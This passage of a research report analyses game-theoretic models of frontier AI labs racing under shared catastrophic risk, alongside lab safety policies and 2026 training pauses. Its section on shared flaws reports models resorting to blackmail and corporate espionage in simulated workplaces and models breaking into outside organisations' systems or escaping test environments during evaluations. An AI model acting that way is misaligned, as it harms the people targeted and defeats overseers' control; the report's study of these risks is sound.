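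A lab that alone bears the harm is more cautious when it can't withdraw its model. Suppose an unsafe model stays on the market and its lab loses L again in the second period. Neither lab would then release first in any of the three cases, because the loss would outweigh any gain from its market share.

The result changes if the harm falls on both labs, whichever one caused it. This is the subject of David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The system is worth V and is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The follower gets a share S of the value, so the expected payoffs are

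leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. A player that lets its rival go first does not reduce the expected loss for either of them, and it gets less of the prize.

With π = 0.8, S = 0.1, I = 1, V = 4 and D = 20, numbers chosen for this report, the leader expects to lose 2.12 and the follower 3.68, so each would rather lead. Raising D to 200 makes the catastrophe ten times as bad. The leader then expects to lose 38.12 and the follower 39.68, so leading is still better by 1.56. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as D rises.

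Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it believes that leading lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2. If the harm from a catastrophe is D = 20, that reduction is worth 2 to the player, and a larger D makes it worth more. Both players can believe they are the more careful one, so both can have this reason to hurry.

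Tan compares leading only with following. In the example, if neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 2.12 or 3.68, so a player that was sure its rival would not deploy would not deploy either. Throughout the suicide region, a believable commitment not to deploy would remove the rival's reason to deploy. A larger D widens this region, and with it the range in which such a commitment would work.

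This agrees with what Abraham and colleagues' model implies about visible caution when the shared danger is large. Tan replies that they describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is a given. The disagreement is therefore about whether the rival can still be influenced. The size of the danger matters a great deal if the rival would respond to restraint, but not if it will deploy as soon as it can.

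In Choi and colleagues' model, shared harm also weakens the motive to get ahead of a cautious rival, but it doesn't reduce fear of missing out. Suppose the risk is 20.5 percent and each lab loses an extra amount X in a catastrophe, whichever lab caused it. If the rival is about to release, X doesn't affect a lab's choice, because the lab will suffer the loss with the same probability whatever it does. But if the rival is testing, a lab that tests too lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20.5 to 3.9 percent. By this report's calculation, both labs testing becomes an equilibrium once X exceeds about 0.16, which is less than a sixth of what a safe model earns in one period. A leader could then prevent the race by committing to test.

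Tan's result also depends on the winner taking almost the entire prize. In the numerical example, if the follower kept 35 percent of the value instead of 10 percent, following would be slightly better than leading. The studies of AI customers found nothing close to a winner-takes-all market, though a system that could do most human work might create one.

Tan argues that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D. But such a disaster might also make them less confident that their systems are safe. In Tan's formula, halving π doubles the value a system must have before leading is better than following.

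### Do different labs' models share flaws?

Both racing and free-riding depend on ρ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risks. The nearest evidence comes from models' mistakes on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten possible answers, the rate across 349 models was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

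Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a weak baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of questions and allowed for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question could look hard because all the models made the same mistake. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

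The distinction may not matter much to a lab watching a rival. If the rival's model fails because the problem is hard for everyone, the failure is still a warning, unless the lab already knew how hard the problem was.

Using models from different developers does little to prevent shared failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the 2.3 percent expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (0.46) as between models from the same developer (0.53).

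Correlation can also vary widely between pairs of labs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared where models fell short on 62 tasks. Most had very similar weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. If dangers followed the same pattern, Anthropic would learn little about Claude's risks from watching Google release Gemini.

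Safety tests give mixed evidence on how closely risks are correlated across models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios and found that every model family was weak at resisting inputs designed to mislead it, which supports a high correlation for attacks on safeguards. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. Eight different models had the best score on at least one kind, and none did on more than two, so a lab whose rival has released safely can't assume that its own model is safe in the same respects.

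Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated workplaces. Some resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when this was necessary to reach their goals. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour is not specific to one company's methods, in an account reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) advises labs to treat serious misalignment in a rival's model as evidence about their own, and to explain why they don't expect the same problem.

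At least one lab has acted on such a warning. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during tests, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The two incidents had different causes. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent escaped through an unknown flaw in its test environment, while Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. The models had similar abilities, but people had also set up both labs' tests badly.

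Shared flaws can also make tests less reliable. Labs often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own developer. Choi and colleagues treat correlation (ρ) and test precision (β) as independent, but if labs rely on AI judges, higher correlation may lower precision. In their model, less precise tests make a race less likely and free-riding more likely.

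## Does a cautious leader make its rivals more careful or less?

A lab that is ahead can spend time on safety without immediately losing first place. Its rivals may then relax too, or they may see a chance to overtake. Most models in this section begin with one lab, the front-runner, that is more capable than the others. The front-runner becomes a Stackelberg leader if it visibly commits to caution and its rivals then respond.

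### A lead as room for caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

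Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking earns the second team s − Δ, while letting the front-runner win earns it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the safest level the front-runner can choose without losing its place is

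s = Δ/e.

If the front-runner's lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, e, it can be completely safe. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety is 0.3, so there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the two teams are level, the front-runner takes no precautions at all. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared races in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

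| Enmity (e) | μ | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. The last row is an exception, because when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

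Adding competitors usually increases the risk. In the first row, where capabilities are public, the risk rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five. The leading AI labs are close in capability and can see this from public rankings. These conditions resemble the more dangerous ones in this model, although each lab still has to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

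### If the front-runner promises to be safe

In this model, the front-runner is only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose it could instead commit to full safety, and the second team saw this before choosing its own safety level. The second team would need to give up only enough safety to overtake the front-runner, so it would set its level just below 1 − Δ. The figures below are this report's calculations for e = 0.5.

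| Lead (Δ) | Disaster risk without a promise | Disaster risk with a promise | Front-runner's payoff without | Front-runner's payoff with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With a small lead, the front-runner's promise to be cautious makes the rival far more careful, because a slow front-runner is easy to beat. The front-runner loses the race but prefers a rival's safe AI to an 80 percent chance of disaster. The rival gains even more, with its payoff rising from 0.10 to 0.90, so each team would like the other to make the promise. With a lead of 0.4, the promise backfires because the front-runner would have been fairly safe anyway, while the less capable team that now wins has to skip many precautions to do so.

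With enmity at e = 1, the front-runner gets nothing if its rival wins, so it would never make the promise. The promise must also be binding, as in Qi's model, because once the rival has settled on a safety of 0.9, a front-runner with a lead of 0.1 could win by reducing its own safety very slightly.

The teams in this model race once, for a prize that only one of them can win. Real labs can change course after seeing what a rival does.

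### Waiting for a rival to catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a complete stop) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold, but when either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

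A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk.

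| Effective hazard | Racing or pacing? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The first boundary is the extra profit growth that each firm gets if both race instead of keeping to the speed of safety. If the hazard is below this, racing is worth the danger even for the two firms together. The second boundary is the growth that a front-runner gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this, a front-runner gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will. The range between the boundaries is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

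In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up. A front-runner at the threshold advances only as fast as safety does, and one slightly above it usually stops and waits. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at speed g. If safety is too far behind, the front-runner would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Restraint by the front-runner works here partly because a rival speeds up in response. The rival adds no danger while it is behind, and the sooner it catches up, the sooner the two can keep a careful pace together. Its speeding up therefore doesn't show that restraint has failed; that depends on whether it slows down once it is level.

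In a numerical example from the paper, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The front-runner is at the threshold with a small lead. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, they are worth 0.340. If the rival also slows down after catching up, they are worth 0.370 by this report's calculation. The front-runner thus gains about 7 percent by slowing down if its rival eventually does the same, and loses less than 2 percent if it doesn't. The rival gains about 36 percent if both slow down, because it catches up without spending anything.

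This argument depends on the assumption that only the more capable firm creates danger. A less careful lab could cause a disaster while still behind, in which case its rush to catch up would itself be dangerous. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

The model holds the rate of safety progress, g, fixed, but its formulas show what would happen if g were higher. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.7, with α = 2 and β = 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria at g = 0.5. At g = 0.7, the boundaries fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If labs could raise g through safety research and shared the results, the research might make rivals more willing to slow down as well as making models safer.

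### How far rivals slow down

Estimating how much rivals would slow requires numbers for the prize and the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supplies some for three labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates.

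A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value and one also wins a prize. A lab a year ahead of another has 2.5 times the other's odds of winning. Slowing down reduces a lab's own odds, while all three labs share the benefit of the lower hazard. A lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if this cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, a cut of 0.25 points is enough to justify the same delay.

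The racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rule may delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then calculated how valuable a head start would have to be for labs to choose it. So the speed of the race is an input, and the model's result is how much a common rule would slow it. If full speed carried only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule would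 reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

Gan also calculated what happens if one lab restrains itself and the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down, but not by much. Even when one lab almost stops, they go only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. By this report's calculation, the lab's restraint alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 61 percent, and the rivals' reaction lowers it further to 57.

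Rivals could also speed up. Extra speed is worth most to a lab when the contest is close. If one of two labs slows, the other becomes the clear favourite and has less to gain from hurrying. But if one of many slows, each of the others becomes a more serious contender and may have more to gain from hurrying. Rivals respond to a slight restraint by slowing if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times each lab's own value, where N is the number of labs. This always holds with two labs, but with four the prize would have to be more than eight times each lab's value. Gan's baseline of three labs and a prize three times each lab's value is exactly at the threshold, so a slight restraint by one lab would have almost no effect on its rivals.

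More safety research also lowers the risk, but labs offset part of the reduction by racing faster. If all three labs had to put 25 percent of their computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

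Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits, will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as it did before. The audits could still reduce the danger in this model by increasing safety effort. But labs in the model can't choose that effort. If they could, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. Real labs don't do this. We can therefore learn little from the model about whether competition lowers safety spending.

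The strength of the contest matters more than anything one lab does. If a head start improved a lab's odds half as much, the racing labs would cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent, a bigger improvement than one lab achieves by nearly stopping. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, no one could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so publication would slow them less.

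### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them play in pairs as competing companies. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

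Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had played unsafe half the time had half that chance.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people with a taste for gambling would play differently. Neither prediction held. They then looked for patterns in how players reacted to each other, so the findings that follow are exploratory.

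A rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise an even chance of switching to about 65 percent. This looks like strategic complements, meaning that each player's choice encourages the other to make the same one.

Falling behind had a weaker and less certain effect, despite the paper's title. If both players had just chosen safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

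If both estimates are right, a player two steps behind a safe rival was about as likely to play unsafe as one level with an unsafe rival, by this report's calculation. Two steps is a large gap in a race that lasts nine or ten rounds on average, because a player must make four more unsafe choices than its rival to get that far ahead. So a careful leader's example should usually have reduced its rival's unsafe play more than its lead increased it.

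But these are associations, and some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make the two players' choices similar even if neither was reacting to the other. In the planned analysis, which allowed for such differences between pairs, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that makes players hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A winner's recklessness hurt only the winner, so a player who fell behind had no reason to fear it. Labs that fear a common catastrophe might respond more strongly to a rival's caution or recklessness.

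### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the race with AI models as players. For the two-player version, the researchers compared how 340 humans and 60 players from each of seven models played the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
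| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, scored between the other two Gemini models. The models also reacted to different things. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of its predictive power for humans and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, at 44 percent.

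Races with three to five players gave a similar split. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of position. Instructions about how much risk to accept affected play far more than position did. In the models tested with these instructions, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

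These results are weak evidence about strategy because the models may not have followed the game. The researchers checked this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A lab that let AI agents make decisions in a real race couldn't assume they would respond to a rival's caution as people do.

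### When a lead provokes the rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always allows more safety, but in the experiment a player who falls behind may take more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce both outcomes. Two countries, one of them ahead, want to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything). Each either races or pauses to put safety first. A country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and its AI is then safe. If a country that races builds it first, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

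A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 in the case below, and each country loses C in a catastrophe. The front-runner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, but 62 percent if it pauses while its rival races. We calculated the table from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Countries level at the start | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
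| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Front-runner pauses, rival races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Both race or both pause | Front-runner pauses, rival races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is between 1.59 and 3.56, a lead does harm. Two evenly matched countries could both pause, but a country that is behind will race against a cautious front-runner, because racing instead of pausing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". When C is between 3.56 and 8.86, a lead helps. Two evenly matched countries might still race out of mutual suspicion, but if one is ahead, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too.

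So a lead gives room for safety if the rival fears a catastrophe enough relative to how much it wants to win. Otherwise, the lead provokes the rival. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the rival would join the front-runner's pause once C exceeded about 1.3, instead of 3.56. Rivals should therefore be easier to calm among labs that sell to developers, where the first-mover advantage is weak, than among labs that expect the first superintelligence to decide everything.

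How much a rival can gain by cutting corners also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a front-runner can be fully safe without being overtaken if its lead is greater than what a rival would gain by skipping every precaution.

A pause by the front-runner can make the world safer even if it provokes the rival to race. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent if the front-runner pauses and its rival races, compared with 15 percent if both race, because the careful country still usually wins. But a front-runner's caution is most dangerous when it guarantees victory to a less careful rival, as it did with a lead of 0.4 in the calculation from Armstrong and colleagues' model.

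The top labs were nearly level in late 2026, so the column for level countries is probably the closer match. Over most of its range, there are two equilibria, one where both sides race and one where both pause. A lab that visibly committed to caution first could therefore lead its rival to do the same, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. If the rival doubted the commitment, both could keep racing even though each would prefer that both paused.

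## Can rivals see and believe a lab's commitment?

In several of these models, a visible commitment to caution can stop a race. But an AI lab does most of its work out of sight. Its rivals may not know whether it has slowed down, and they may not believe a promise to do so.

### When the follower can misread the leader

Suppose each firm in the output game from the start of this report has only two options. The leader can produce 1/2, as in Stackelberg's game, or 1/3, as in Cournot's. The follower can produce 1/4 or 1/3. The table lists the leader's profit first and then the follower's, both multiplied by 144 to give whole numbers.

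| | Follower makes 1/4 | Follower makes 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes 1/2 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| Leader makes 1/3 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If the follower can see that the leader has made 1/2, its best response is 1/4, and the leader earns 18. If both choose at once, the leader earns more by making 1/3 whatever the follower does, so both make 1/3 and each earns 16.

Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's output 5 percent of the time and starts out certain that the leader will make 1/2. If it sees 1/3, it assumes it has misread and makes 1/4 anyway. But the leader can then make 1/3 and earn 20, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither firm randomizes, the only equilibrium left is 1/3 each. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage.

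*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) replies that Bagwell's result holds only if firms never randomise. It shows that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to Stackelberg's when the noise is small, and that one theory of how players choose between equilibria selects it. In the example, by this report's calculation, the leader produces 1/2 with 95 percent probability and 1/3 otherwise. A follower that sees 1/3 can't tell whether the leader produced 1/3 or the follower misread 1/2, so it responds with 1/3 only 57 percent of the time. The leader earns 17.8 on average, almost as much as with perfect visibility.

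*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that also counts against Bagwell's prediction. People played four versions of a similar game, with signals of different quality, and the experiment found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

Slight noise is therefore probably a small problem in practice, but heavy noise is a serious one. If the follower in the example misreads the leader more than 20 percent of the time, the leader does better with 1/3 even if the follower believes everything it sees. Observing the leader may also be costly. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, even a small observation cost makes commitment worthless. If the follower is sure what the leader will do, it won't pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to keep its commitment.

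Being able to check a lab's promise matters most when the lab would like to break it. In Qi's model, a lab that has promised a late release wants to release just before its rival, so a promise that the rival can't check is useless. In Choi and colleagues' case with a 21.5 percent risk, a lab whose rival is testing does best to test as well, so neither needs to check on the other. But even there, a rival that firmly expects an early release may assume it has misread any signs of caution and release too.

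### What labs can see of each other

Anyone can use a new model on the day it comes out, measure its abilities and note its price. Safety testing is much harder to observe. A rival can attack the released model's safeguards to see how well they hold, but it can't tell how long the lab tested them or which warnings it ignored. It is therefore easier for a lab to prove that it has been fast than that it has been careful.

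Anthropic's published accounts of its tests run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Amodei's remedy is to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and voluntary monitoring has no such penalties behind it. An evaluator without that power could still let rivals know whether a lab is keeping its promise, but penalties would be needed to stop the lab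 from breaking it.

### A lead that nobody can see

In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh show how a hidden lead can undermine pacing. A new capability becomes visible to rivals, and dangerous, only after a fixed lag, L. Both firms advance at the speed of safety, g, and each will start racing if it sees the other go faster. A firm that secretly races goes unnoticed for a time L and builds a lead of L × (1 − g), which its rival can't close if both race from then on.

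Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is too low, and can survive any lag if the danger is high enough. In between, it survives only if the lag is short. By this report's calculation, in the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2) with a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that allows pacing is 0.20 if the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant 0.7, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. Time has no particular unit here, but a racing firm would raise its profit by about half in 0.20 units if its rival stood still. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

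A lab that tests for longer before release also hides its new capability for longer, so from outside it may seem to be building a secret lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress before release, for example through METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A lab could then test for longer without hiding its progress from rivals.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can only race or stop for good. Developing the technology beyond today's frontier risks a disaster that would ruin both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would want to stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops alone falls behind while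 the danger continues, so both firms racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. Faster detection rules out this equilibrium, but each firm then prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. In that case, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm that will soon find out loses little by waiting. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when the news arrives faster still.

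Fudenberg and Koh quote two lab leaders who described much the same problem in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### Promises on paper

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. The company sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Rivals could read the promise, and breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, but the company could also rewrite it.

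The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already included an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the total risk. It would also publicly acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to act. Abraham and colleagues' model rests on the same reasoning.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

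With this clause, OpenAI announces a follower's best response in advance, which could deter a rival from cutting its safeguards. In Choi and colleagues' case with a 20.5 percent risk, both labs release early, although both would earn more if both tested. But if a lab knew that its rival would match an early release at once, releasing early would earn it only 0.283 instead of 0.300, so it would do better to test. The threat to match is credible because the rival earns more by matching than by waiting. A promise by the rival to keep testing for as long as the other lab does would be less credible, because the rival could gain by releasing first.

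A deterrent works only on labs that have something to lose. A developer that is far behind, or that doesn't expect to bear the consequences of an accident, might release a dangerous system anyway, giving OpenAI grounds to lower its requirements. OpenAI's use of the word "may" also leaves rivals unsure how it would respond.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). According to TIME, the new policy allows for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead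 in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

In the same article, Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. The Center for AI Safety cited the February decision when it organised a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

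Anthropic's argument is strong if rivals will race whatever it does, as Tan assumes, but weaker if they would respond to restraint. Amodei himself says they respond to Anthropic's example. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when Anthropic is ahead. But rivals have less reason to copy a pause, which mostly costs money, than a practice that partly offsets its expense by attracting staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by staying in front to set an example, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race.

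The new condition is also hard for rivals to check. Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and in late 2026 the answer depended on which ranking it used. To predict whether Anthropic will hold back, a rival has to guess whether Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead. The old promise also depended on Anthropic's judgement, but only about its own models and safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

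Both companies did hold back later that year. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

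On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

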